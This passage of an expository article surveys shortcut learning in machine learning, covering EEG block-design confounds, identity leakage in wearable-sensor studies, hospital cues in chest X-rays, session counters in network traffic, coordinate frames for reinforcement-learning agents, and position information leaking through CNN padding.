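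Six volunteers each saw 50 photographs of every kind of object, for half a second apiece. All 50 photographs of one kind appeared in a single 25-second block, followed by a blank screen for 10 seconds. EEG voltages drift slowly for reasons unrelated to what a person sees, such as changes in the electrical potential of the skin. The researchers assigned photographs to the training and test data at random, so nearly every test recording had training recordings from the same block. A network could therefore identify the kind of object by recognising the block.

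Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed the published recordings and found that the choice of network hardly mattered. A simple linear classifier scored 94.0%. The original network still scored 92.9% on a single millisecond of data, taken from a random moment after each picture appeared. The brain's response to a picture changes over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that scores this well on one random millisecond is probably using something that stays constant throughout the block.

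Li and colleagues then recorded a new volunteer looking at the same photographs, once in blocks and once in random order. They also gave the randomly ordered recordings false labels, assigning one arbitrary label to each block of 50 pictures. The table shows the accuracy of the linear classifier and a convolutional network, with and without a filter that removes slow drift by keeping only frequencies between 14 and 71 Hz.

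| Order of pictures and labels | Linear, unfiltered | Convolutional, unfiltered | Linear, filtered | Convolutional, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, true labels | 100% | 85.9% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random order, true labels | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random order, false block labels | 100% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

With the objects in random order, the classifiers could not identify them at all, but could identify the block almost perfectly even though each block contained a mixture of objects. Block cues are therefore enough to produce the high scores, at least in this volunteer's recordings.

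Splitting the original data by person gave weaker evidence. When Li and colleagues trained on five of the volunteers and tested on the sixth, accuracy on full-length recordings was between 2.7% and 3.4%. Accuracy could have been this low because the networks had learned each person's drift, or because differences in brains and electrode placement produced different responses to the same object.

The published version, Li, Johansen and colleagues' *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, added a test that avoids this ambiguity. The researchers recorded one person in several runs of blocks, trained on one run and tested on another. When the two runs presented the objects in different orders, accuracy was at chance even without filtering. When the order was the same, accuracy on unfiltered data fell sharply but stayed above chance. Some of the drift evidently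 follows a similar course in each run, so holding out a whole session doesn't remove the shortcut if the labels still depend on the time since the session began. Li and colleagues also examined 122 recent papers on EEG classification and judged that a significant fraction had problems of this kind.

### What filtering removed

The 2017 paper described a filter that would have removed the drift. When Li and colleagues found no sign of it in the released data, Spampinato told them by email that the description was a misprint. Li and colleagues then applied their own filters to the data and reran the original network. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4% when they removed everything below 14 Hz, and to just under 30% with cut-offs of 10 Hz and 5 Hz.

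This is the closest the dispute comes to a test of re-encoding, because such a filter, much like differencing, cancels a constant offset and weakens slow changes. Filtering removed most of the score, but what was left was still about 12 times the chance level.

The remaining accuracy is hard to interpret because the convolutional network could still identify arbitrary blocks 47.7% of the time after filtering (bottom row of the table). This is probably because a filter removes slow voltages but keeps the strength of the fast oscillations, which can itself change slowly. For example, someone who tenses their jaw for half a minute adds fast muscle activity to the whole block. Similarly, with the tracker that stretched distances by 10%, subtracting positions removed the offset but left the scale. The linear classifier cannot easily measure the strength of an oscillation whose peaks fall at unpredictable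 moments, which would explain why it failed after filtering.

Subtracting each block's average voltage would not resolve the question either. Each kind of object appeared in only one block, so subtracting the average removes any steady response to that object along with the drift. Subtracting a session baseline can separate signal from context only if the session includes more than one label.

### The original authors' reply

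Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that they had used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift had inflated the result, but denied that drift explained all of it. When they kept only oscillations between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They argued that activity this fast is unlikely to carry a slow drift, but this argument doesn't address slow changes in the activity's strength.

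They tested for drift directly using the blank screens between blocks. A network that had learned to track time should assign a blank interval to the block just before or just after it. Their networks did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. This is evidence against a drift that continues smoothly through the blanks, but weaker evidence against anything that stops when the pictures stop, such as the way a person holds their eyes and face while watching.

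Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the random-order experiment with 25 pictures of each kind. With false block labels, networks trained on all six people together scored at most 15.8% with any filter they tried, far below the scores Li and colleagues had found. The gap between the two groups' results was somewhat smaller when Palazzo and colleagues trained a separate network for each person. With a filter like that of Li and colleagues, their version of the convolutional network then scored 33.5% on true blocks and 19.6% on false ones, whereas Li and colleagues had reported averages of 53.4% and 53.3%. Block cues were therefore weaker in the original laboratory's recordings, but the 19.6% score suggests they were not negligible.

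Palazzo and colleagues blamed the difference on the recording conditions. Li and colleagues' volunteers had watched pictures for more than 23 minutes without a reported break, whereas the original sessions lasted about four minutes. Palazzo and colleagues said that attention can lapse within eight minutes and that a bored person's EEG contains little except drift. They also defended training one network on everyone's data, arguing that drift differs between people, so a shared network should learn to ignore it. But each person's blocks still appeared in both the training and test data, so a network could learn a separate rule for each person. The short sessions also added a new cue, because each contained only ten of the 40 kinds of object. A network that recognised the person and the session could therefore guess correctly 10% of the time.

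The reply contains no positive result with the pictures in random order. With true labels, Palazzo and colleagues' own networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0%. The researchers attributed these scores to rapid switching between kinds of object, which they said suppresses the brain's response.

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues tested a slower version in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. One man viewed 40,000 photographs over ten sessions. Each photograph appeared for two seconds, with a one-second gap between photographs. Every run of 400 photographs contained ten of each kind in random order, and he usually took a break after about three runs. In all 100 runs, the average EEG showed a clear response when a photograph appeared, which suggests that he was watching.

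The best of eight classifiers scored 7.0%. Two others beat chance, at 5.0% and 5.1%, while the original network scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%. A single EEG response does seem to contain some information about the object, but far less than the earlier figures implied. The result comes from one person, whose 20-minute runs were longer than Palazzo and colleagues recommend. Even so, no experiment described here has come close to 48.8% once the kind of object was no longer tied to the time of recording.

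Ahmed and colleagues included equal numbers of each class in every run, in random order, so knowing the run or the time did not help predict the label. They therefore had no need to filter out the drift or keep whole runs out of the training data, and did neither. They write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", and that recordings in which the class depends on the time cannot be repaired. Randomising the order before recording solved the problem for EEG data like these, whereas filtering afterwards had only reduced it.

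### Recognising the person instead of the illness

Medical studies with phones and wearable sensors often take many recordings from each participant. A record-wise split assigns these recordings to the training and test sets at random, so the same people appear in both. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The Need to Approximate the Use-Case in Clinical Machine Learning*, compared the two on a public dataset of everyday activities and in a simulation. They found record-wise splits often greatly overstated accuracy for new people. Of the studies they reviewed that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, almost half had used record-wise splits.

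The journal published an exchange with the paper's reviewers, *Using and Understanding Cross-Validation Strategies* (2017), in which Max Little objected that subject-wise splitting can overestimate error. If people differ greatly and the study is small, the test subjects may be unlike anyone in the training set, and the measured error will be higher than a larger study would find. The appropriate split also depends on the use. A phone that learns its owner's habits will be used by the same person again, so testing it on strangers doesn't measure how well it will work for its owner. A tool for diagnosing new patients does need to be tested on people who weren't in the training set.

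A gap between the two splits is not enough to show that a model recognised people. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) devised a more specific test in *Detecting the Impact of Subject Characteristics on Machine Learning-based Diagnostic Applications*. They shuffle the diagnoses among participants, so that the labels no longer relate to health, but give all of one person's recordings the same label. If a model trained with a record-wise split still beats chance, it must be recognising individuals and using the label it learned for each one.

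If 20 people each record 50 walks and half the people are randomly labelled "ill", a network that can identify each walker will be right almost every time on a record-wise split but about half the time on new people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found such identity confounding in several real digital-health datasets. The test measures what a model can learn from identity when nothing else predicts the label, so it doesn't show exactly how much identity contributed to an accurate diagnosis.

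Subtracting each person's average would remove some of these cues, such as the angle at which someone usually wears a sensor, but whether this is safe depends on the task. In activity recognition, everyone both walks and sits, so the average need not favour either label. In diagnosis, each person is usually either ill or healthy throughout the study. If the illness makes someone walk more slowly in every recording, subtracting their average speed removes the symptom, just as subtracting a block's average could remove the response to an object.

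### Hospitals and body position in chest X-rays

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token. The study collected 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from the Indiana University network.

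They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. On their combined data, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every National Institutes of Health image, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of images.

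These tests showed that the hospital was easy to detect and useful for the task, but the weaker result in Indiana might still have come from differences in patients or equipment. The researchers therefore selected images to vary how common pneumonia was at the two training sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own sites. When one site's rate was ten times the other's, performance rose on the training sites but not in Indiana. Since only the link between hospital and disease had changed, this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

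DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Many early datasets took their positive and negative images from different sources. A network trained on one such dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources and about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Maps of the pixels that influenced its output often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters marking the left or right side of the body and features related to the patient's position. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut may still work at another hospital, so a good score there doesn't prove that the network detects the disease.

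Re-encoding the images could remove only some of the cues that identify a hospital. Aligning every image by the outline of the lungs would hide a shift or tilt of the patient, and cropping around the lungs would remove a marker near the edge. Neither would hide the direction of the X-ray beam, which changes how large the heart appears, or the processing that each machine applies to its images. Subtracting a hospital's average image would leave the marker visible wherever its position varied. In Zech and colleagues' data, the change that worked was making pneumonia equally common at both sites.

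### Counters in network traffic

Computers send data in packets, each with a header that contains addresses and bookkeeping numbers. The packets in one connection form a session. Network operators train classifiers to tell which website or application produced a session when its contents are encrypted. Some of the bookkeeping numbers start at a random value in each session and then increase gradually, so their leading digits identify the session. If a random split puts some of a session's packets in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier can get the label by matching these digits to those in the training data.

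In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) audited two leading classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, on ten classes from each of two datasets, retraining the classifiers for every test. They first randomised the network addresses and port numbers, which are also powerful shortcuts. Average accuracies were then 0.63 and 0.60 in the set-ups that divided sessions into several examples. Randomising the session-specific fields as well, including packet identifiers, sequence numbers and checksums, lowered them to 0.57 and 0.55. Randomising time-related fields instead gave 0.57 and 0.56.

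Results on one of the datasets, CSTNET-TLS1.3, suggest that the classifiers could substitute one cue for another. YaTC's accuracy there averaged 0.76 on the unmodified data and about 0.71 when either the session fields or the time fields were randomised. Randomising both reduced it to 0.59, a loss of 0.17, although the two separate losses add up to only about 0.10. The combined test also randomised the server's name, which may account for some of the difference. An auditor who masked one field at a time would still have underestimated how much the classifier depended on such fields.

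Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested the classifiers with the data preparation that their developers proposed. With that preparation, randomising all the suspect fields reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.59 for ET-BERT and from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC. Those fields included addresses, so the larger drop cannot be attributed to session counters alone.

A counter with a random start is almost ideal for re-encoding. If one session's packets have the identifiers 1001, 1002 and 1003 and another's have 2201, 2202 and 2203, subtracting the first value turns both into 0, 1 and 2. For sequence numbers, this would also preserve the size of each increase, which reflects how much data the computer sent and may be a legitimate clue to the website. Randomising the field removes that clue along with the shortcut, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from legitimate information. However, subtraction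 needs an earlier packet from the same session, so it wouldn't work for a classifier that receives one packet at a time. It also makes no sense for addresses and port numbers, which are labels rather than quantities.

Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, trained simple classifiers to detect network attacks from a single header field at a time, using a dataset with separate sessions of each attack. In one test, they mixed two sessions and split the packets at random. In another, they trained on one session and tested on the other. Most session identifiers did better in the mixed test, as expected if they work by matching packets to sessions. A few did well in both. The destination port, for example, still identified some attacks in the second session, but this did not make it a general sign of an attack.

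Whether an audit detects a shortcut can depend heavily on which session the auditor holds out. In one flooding attack, a classifier that saw only the size of each packet was 100% accurate on a random split of the second session and on the fourth session, where the attack packets had a similar size. On the third session, where the sizes were different, its accuracy was 3.2%. An auditor who tested only on the fourth session would have missed this failure. Changing the origin would not help, because the attacker actually sent packets of a different size.

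Time was also a shortcut in a recording of the Mirai attack, which takes over household devices. Every packet before a certain moment was harmless and the attack came afterwards, so a classifier given only the timestamp was 99.7% accurate on a random split. Subtracting the recording's start time would not have removed this cue, because the attack would still begin at a fixed point relative to the start. Using the gaps between successive packets would remove both the time of day and the time since the start, but still show a sudden flood of traffic. Kostas and colleagues recommend features that describe several packets together, though a detector that uses gaps could still miss an attack that sends packets at an ordinary pace.

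## Simulated agents trained with absolute and with relative coordinates

Researchers can run a simulation twice with the same task and network, changing only the coordinates the network receives. Existing recordings rarely allow this comparison. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in a simulated world and learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Relative coordinates could make a task easier for the agent to learn, and could also stop it from relying on locations that later change. A higher score in the training world shows only that learning became easier. To detect a location shortcut, researchers need to test the agent after something has moved.

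### A grid with the agent at its centre

*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) studied agents that move one square at a time around a walled grid of 7 by 7 squares until they reach a goal. Charniak trained agents on between 1 and 16 layouts and tested them on 10 others, in which the goal was on a square that had never held it in training. He repeated each experiment 20 times.

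With the ordinary grid, agents that always took the move with the highest estimated value completed at most 9% of the test layouts. Grids with the agent on the same square look almost identical wherever the goal is, so the network had mostly learned which way to move from each square. Agents trained on a single layout headed for where the goal had been in that layout. Many agents also got stuck in loops. Sampling moves from learned probabilities breaks such loops, and agents that did this after training on 16 layouts completed 28% of the test layouts.

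Charniak then redrew the grid with the agent always at its centre, enlarging it to 11 by 11 squares so that the whole room stayed in view. Completion rose from 28% to 90%. A wall on the agent's left always occupies the same square in the centred grid, so the network only has to learn once not to walk into it. In the ordinary grid, the network has to learn this separately for each square where the wall can appear.

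With one training layout, centring raised completion only from 18% to 35%, probably because it preserves direction. If the goal was above and to the left of the start in that layout, going up and left still earns the reward. Charniak next built the grid's symmetries into the network, so that it had to treat all four directions and their mirror images alike. The network could then favour up over down only if something in the grid differed between them. Completion after training on one layout rose to 89%.

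Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested whether a view centred on the agent also helps with unfamiliar combinations of objects and actions. Their agent followed written instructions in a room of 9 by 9 squares. In training, it practised fetching ten objects but put only three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven there. Agents with a fixed overhead view of the whole room succeeded in 40% of test trials. Agents with a view of 5 by 5 squares that moved with them succeeded in 60%, although their accuracy in training was lower (93% against 99%). These are averages over five agents per condition, and results varied widely between agents.

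Hill and colleagues attribute the gain from the scrolling view to the agent's constant position in the picture. They also tested two other explanations. The scrolling view hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember what it had seen. However, agents scored 64% with a scrolling window large enough to show the whole room at all times, so the gain did not depend on hiding part of it. The fixed view might also have been harder because a carried object covered the agent and concealed its position, but making the agent visible behind the object did not help, with a score of 38% against 42%.

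This result shows that the coordinate frame can affect how well an agent reuses what it has learned, even when the test changes something other than location. It does not show that agents with the fixed view had learned a location shortcut, because the room was the same in training and testing.

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) report in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* that agents did better on unseen levels of two-dimensional arcade games when the image they received was rotated, shifted and cropped. Human designers made some of the levels, and a generator made the others. Cropping removes part of the level as well as changing the frame, so a gain from the combined treatment does not isolate the effect of the coordinates, whereas the large scrolling window does.

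### Coordinates relative to an object

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the picture with a list of objects. For Atari video games, a program reads each object's type and position directly from the game's memory and computes its velocity from successive positions. The researchers choose one object as the anchor, usually the figure that the player controls, and describe everything relative to it. They call the result Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor, or ORCA. If object i has position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, and the anchor has position pₐ, velocity vₐ and heading φ, the new values are

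pᵢ′ = R(−φ)·(pᵢ − pₐ)

vᵢ′ = R(−φ)·(vᵢ − vₐ)

where R(−φ) is the rotation that turns the anchor's heading onto the first axis. A cauldron five units to the player's right is at (5, 0) wherever the two are on the screen, so an agent that has learned to step right towards it in one place will do so everywhere. The Atari figures have no meaningful heading, so the researchers omitted the rotation, and the Atari results are evidence about shifts only.

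Relative coordinates do not change when the whole scene shifts, but they can still reveal where the player is within it. If the list includes a landmark fixed at (2.5, 2.5), its relative position is (−3, 1) only when the player is at (5.5, 1.5). Derstroff and colleagues count such landmarks as an advantage because they restore information that some games require. However, the landmarks also let an agent learn a rule that depends on its position in the room.

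In their main experiment, Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each kind of agent in each game. They trained two networks, each in a version with absolute coordinates and a version with relative coordinates. One was a transformer, which can relate every object to every other and accepts them in any order. They call the version with relative coordinates ORBiT. The other was a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that read the objects from fixed places in a list. They also trained a convolutional network on the raw picture.

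They measured performance by the human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) / |human score − random score|

A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player. The averages include only the middle half of the results, to limit the influence of extreme ones. Switching from absolute to relative coordinates raised the average from 0.54 to 1.10 for the transformer and from 0.62 to 0.77 for the simpler network. The network trained on pictures scored 0.69.

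The averages conceal large differences between games. The table gives mean game scores for seven of the 13.

| Game | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative | Simpler network, absolute | Simpler network, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,226 | 1,265 |
| Boxing | −11 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 217 | 2,449 | 2,399 | 3,643 |
| Breakout | 323 | 330 | 131 | 193 |
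| Pong | 18 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Kangaroo | 4,946 | 3,526 | 4,344 | 3,756 |
| Frostbite | 258 | 261 | 516 | 288 |

In Boxing, the simpler network scored 93 with absolute coordinates, while the transformer scored −11 with the same coordinates. They contained enough information to play well, but the transformer didn't learn to use it in the training time allowed. Part of the transformer's large average gain from switching to relative coordinates therefore reflects how poorly it did with absolute ones. Derstroff and colleagues say that a few games, such as Asterix, account for most of the difference between the two networks' gains.

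The transformer's mean score was lower with relative coordinates than with absolute ones in Pong and Kangaroo. The Kangaroo result depends on one exceptional run with absolute coordinates, which scored 12,680. The average of the middle half of scores was slightly higher with relative coordinates (3,727 against 3,435). Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, but say they need more data to be sure. Loss of information cannot be the whole explanation, because the simpler network scored 18 in Pong with either kind of coordinates. In Frostbite, the simpler network's mean was 516 with absolute coordinates and 288 with relative ones, but its runs with absolute coordinates varied so much that the difference may be chance.

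### Altered games

All the scores above come from the games in which the agents trained. Derstroff and colleagues tested for reliance on location by altering the games without retraining the agents. They then calculated how much of its original score each agent kept, measuring scores from the lowest possible score.

When the whole scene was shifted, performance fell by 50% for the transformer with absolute coordinates, 44% for the simpler network and 88% for the network trained on pictures. With relative coordinates, the inputs were identical before and after the shift, so the small losses of about 1% and 5% are random variation between games. The other agents' losses are more informative because only the origin had changed. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the transformer with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −15. With relative coordinates, it scored only 13 in training but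 14 after the shift, so a comparison based only on unaltered games would have favored the more fragile agent.

Another set of tests changed the content of ten games, for example by moving ice floes or stopping all the cars. The transformer's performance fell by 30% with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones, while the simpler network's fell by 62% and 7%. The performance of the network trained on pictures fell by 7%. Some of these changes were not shifts, so the invariance guarantee does not explain every gain from relative coordinates. In a version of Pong with an invisible opponent, the transformer scored −20 with absolute coordinates and 14 with relative ones.

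The 4% average also leaves out the worst quarter of the results. When the researchers started Ms. Pac-Man at its second level, the score of the transformer with relative coordinates fell from 2,449 to 214. Changing the order of the objects in the list cut the simpler network's score by 85% to 93% with either type of coordinates, because the network had learned to rely on each object's place in the list. The transformer, which ignores the order, was unaffected.

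### The choice of anchor

The strongest evidence about why relative coordinates help comes from a game called Tag, which Derstroff and colleagues designed for the purpose. The player chases one target around a square arena, among five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. The objects have headings, so the coordinates turn with the anchor as well as moving with it. The velocities then need an extra correction for the anchor's own turning. If the anchor moves at speed vₐ and turns at rate ωₐ, an object with speed v and heading θ has the relative velocity

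vₓ′ = v·cos(θ − θₐ) − vₐ + ωₐ·y′

vᵧ′ = v·sin(θ − θₐ) − ωₐ·x′

where θₐ is the anchor's heading and (x′, y′) is the object's relative position. A landmark stands still, so v is zero. If the player drives straight ahead at 0.3 units per step, the landmark appears to approach at 0.3, as a lamp post does to a driver.

The researchers retrained the agents with different anchors and counted how often each caught the target in 500 steps.

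| Coordinates | Transformer | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Absolute | 1.8 | 5.6 |

All four anchors protect agents equally against a shift of the whole arena, but agents trained with two of them could hardly play, so this invariance alone cannot explain why the player-centred agents succeeded. Coordinates relative to a fixed landmark differ from absolute coordinates only by a constant change of origin and axes. They would protect an agent if the origin moved, but the same chase would still have different coordinates in different parts of the arena.

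Anchoring to a distractor also preserves the information needed for the chase, since the network could recover the direction from player to target by subtracting one relative position from the other. But the distractor wanders and turns at random, which makes the other objects appear to swing around it, and the network would have to correct for this motion at every step. With the player or the target as the anchor, the input directly includes the distance between them.

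The number of distractors made little difference to the player-centred transformer. Trained with five distractors, it made 21.9 catches when tested with none and 22.5 when tested with ten. It also made 21.9 catches with the landmarks removed, so it did not need them to work out where it was.

For table football, Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball as the anchor because none of the agent's eleven figures is an obvious centre. They trained agents in simulation to play the full game, with four rods on each side, and then had them play each other in matches of 50,000 goals. The transformer with absolute coordinates scored 73 goals against the one with relative coordinates. But it was a weak opponent, and scored only 3,895 against a simpler network that also used absolute coordinates. That simpler network scored 330 against the transformer with relative coordinates, though those two agents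 differed in both network and input.

An engineer has to choose the anchor by hand, and the anchor must always be present and correctly located. Derstroff and colleagues assumed perfect object detection. They did not test an alternative, which is to give the network the displacement between every pair of objects. This has the same invariance without needing an anchor, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects.

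### Tasks that favour a fixed view

The best coordinate frame can depend on the network's task. The simulation in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) is based on experiments with chimpanzees in which a subordinate animal got more food when a dominant one could not see some of it. The agent plays the subordinate. It gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see.

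The researchers first left out movement and trained a network on labelled examples to judge whether the dominant could see the food. With a fixed overhead view, the network exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data. With the subordinate's own view, it reached only about 83% after 20. The answer depends on the positions of the food and the dominant and on which way the dominant faces. The subordinate's position doesn't affect it, so measuring everything from there adds irrelevant variation. This fits the results from Tag, where a poorly chosen anchor made a simple relation harder to find.

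The ranking reversed when the agent had to walk to the food and learn from rewards. Labash and colleagues tested each view with compass directions, such as north, and with directions relative to the agent, such as forward. Only the agent's own view combined with relative directions worked well. This agent ate 93% of the food it should have eaten and avoided 99% of the food it should have left.

Combining the agent's own view with compass moves failed because the input did not include the agent's heading. An agent that saw food straight ahead could not tell whether to move north or east. The canonicalization formula ends with a rotation that turns the network's answer back into the original axes, and this setup lacked that step. Changing the frame of the input but not the output can make a task harder.

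Crowd simulations gave similarly mixed results. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) trained virtual pedestrians to reach their goals without colliding. They compared absolute coordinates, coordinates centred on the pedestrian, and egocentric coordinates, which also turn with the pedestrian. In a scene where 12 pedestrians crossed a circle, those using egocentric coordinates earned the most reward after a search over 1,800 training runs. In later tests on four scenes, egocentric or centred coordinates were usually best.

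The exception was a scene with random starting points, goals and obstacles, where the most energy-efficient pedestrians used absolute coordinates and chose their velocity along fixed axes. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the sharp turns that random goals require, whereas pedestrians in the other scenes mostly walked forward.

All three versions, including the two relative ones, gave the pedestrian its own absolute position as input, so none of them could have removed a location shortcut. Letting the pedestrians sense their distance to the walls brought little overall benefit, probably because the walls never moved and a pedestrian could infer where they were from its own position. A pedestrian that navigated this way would probably walk into a wall that had been moved.

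Absolute position can also be part of the intended signal. In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) studied a search for coins in a virtual field, where most of the coins lay in four clusters. They trained 50 agents, each first to imitate a different recording of a human player and then to improve by reinforcement learning. One version received only its absolute position. Another also received whether a coin was nearby and the compass direction of the nearest one. The agents with both kinds of information did better in 37 of 50 cases after imitation and in all 50 after reinforcement learning.

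Agents with only the relative information did worse than the others. They had no memory, so whenever no coin was nearby, every place in the field looked the same to them. When the researchers moved the clusters, 46 of the 50 agents with both kinds of information collected more than 80% of the coins, but only after 2 million more training steps. This shows that they could adapt quickly, but not how much they had relied on the old locations.

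### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the training levels always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. The agent could still play the game, but it had learned to reach the end, which had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin.

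Counting coins is a poor way to detect this shortcut, because an agent can collect a coin that happens to lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have gained this small advantage just by avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

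Relative coordinates do not remove this cue. Suppose the end wall is at position 60 and the coin at 58. For an agent at 10, the wall is 50 units to the right and the coin is 48. For an agent at 40, the distances are 20 and 18. An agent that sees only relative coordinates cannot learn "go to position 58", but it can still earn the reward in every training level by following "keep going right" or "approach the wall". If the coin moves to 30, an agent that follows either rule will carry on past it.

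Measuring positions from the coin would not help either, because the agent approaches the coin from the left in every training level and can still learn to keep going right. A network with built-in mirror symmetry, like Charniak's, could not have a fixed preference for the right, but it could still learn to head for the far end of the level. Changing the origin or axes does not change the distance between the coin and the wall, so it cannot separate the two.

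In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents became less likely to ignore the coin and run for the wall as the coin's position varied more during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins placed anywhere in it. With that spread, an agent that ran for the wall could miss the coin and lose the reward during training.

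## Absolute position inside image networks and language models

Every pixel in an image and every word in a text has a position that a network could use as a shortcut. Engineers usually rely on network designs that should ignore this position, rather than re-encoding it by hand. Examples include filters that work the same way everywhere in an image and language models that compare words by the distance between them. These designs remove the fixed origin for measuring position, but a network can still infer position from the edges of an image or the first word of a text.

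### How the edge of an image reveals position

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights. At each location, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. In one dimension, a filter f with 2k + 1 weights turns an image x into

y[t] = Σ f[j]·x[t − j], summed over j from −k to k

If an object moves three pixels to the right, so does its trace in y, which makes the operation equivariant. Keeping only the average or the maximum of y should then make the output invariant.

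At the edge of an image, part of the filter extends past the last pixel. Networks commonly fill the gap with zeros (zero padding) to keep the output the same size as the input. Suppose a row of seven pixels all have the value 1, and each layer replaces each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Image | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
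| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The pixels in the image all start with the same value, but after three layers each pixel's value shows how far it is from the nearer end.

The edge also determines which filter responses are lost. Suppose a filter copies each pixel one place to the left. A bright pixel at the right end of a row moves one place inward, but one at the left end lands outside the image and is lost. The maximum of the row is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so even the maximum depends on where the pixel was. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) demonstrated this effect using a network with one layer, one 5 by 5 filter and a final step that kept only the maximum. The network perfectly separated images with a patch in the top left corner from images with the same patch in the bottom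 right.

### Reading position out of trained networks

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for position information in VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained to classify photographs. They froze both networks and trained a small read-out on the internal features to produce the same map for every photograph, for example one that brightens steadily from left to right. The map is unrelated to what the photograph shows, so the read-out can succeed only if the features encode their location.

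The score was the correlation between the read-out's ranking of the pixels by brightness and the correct ranking. A read-out that worked directly on the pixels scored 0.012, while read-outs that used features from VGG16 and ResNet-152 scored 0.742 and 0.933. Both networks' features gave higher scores on plain black images (0.751 and 0.987), which contain no sky or floor to indicate location.

Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its score from 0.742 to 0.381. That test is imperfect because VGG16 had learned its weights with the padding, so removing it may have disrupted the features in other ways. Islam and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by adding padding to the read-out that worked directly on pixels. Its score rose from 0.012 to 0.274 with one row of zeros around the image and to 0.397 with two.

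### Padding as the source of a shortcut

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network uses this information to classify. They made small images with a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to report which block was on the left. In training, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. One test set kept this pairing and the other reversed it. The network had four convolutional layers and kept only the maximum response of each filter at the end.

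| Treatment of the edge | Same pairing | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the image | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding, which continues the image from its opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution, output larger than the image | 89.7% | 89.7% |

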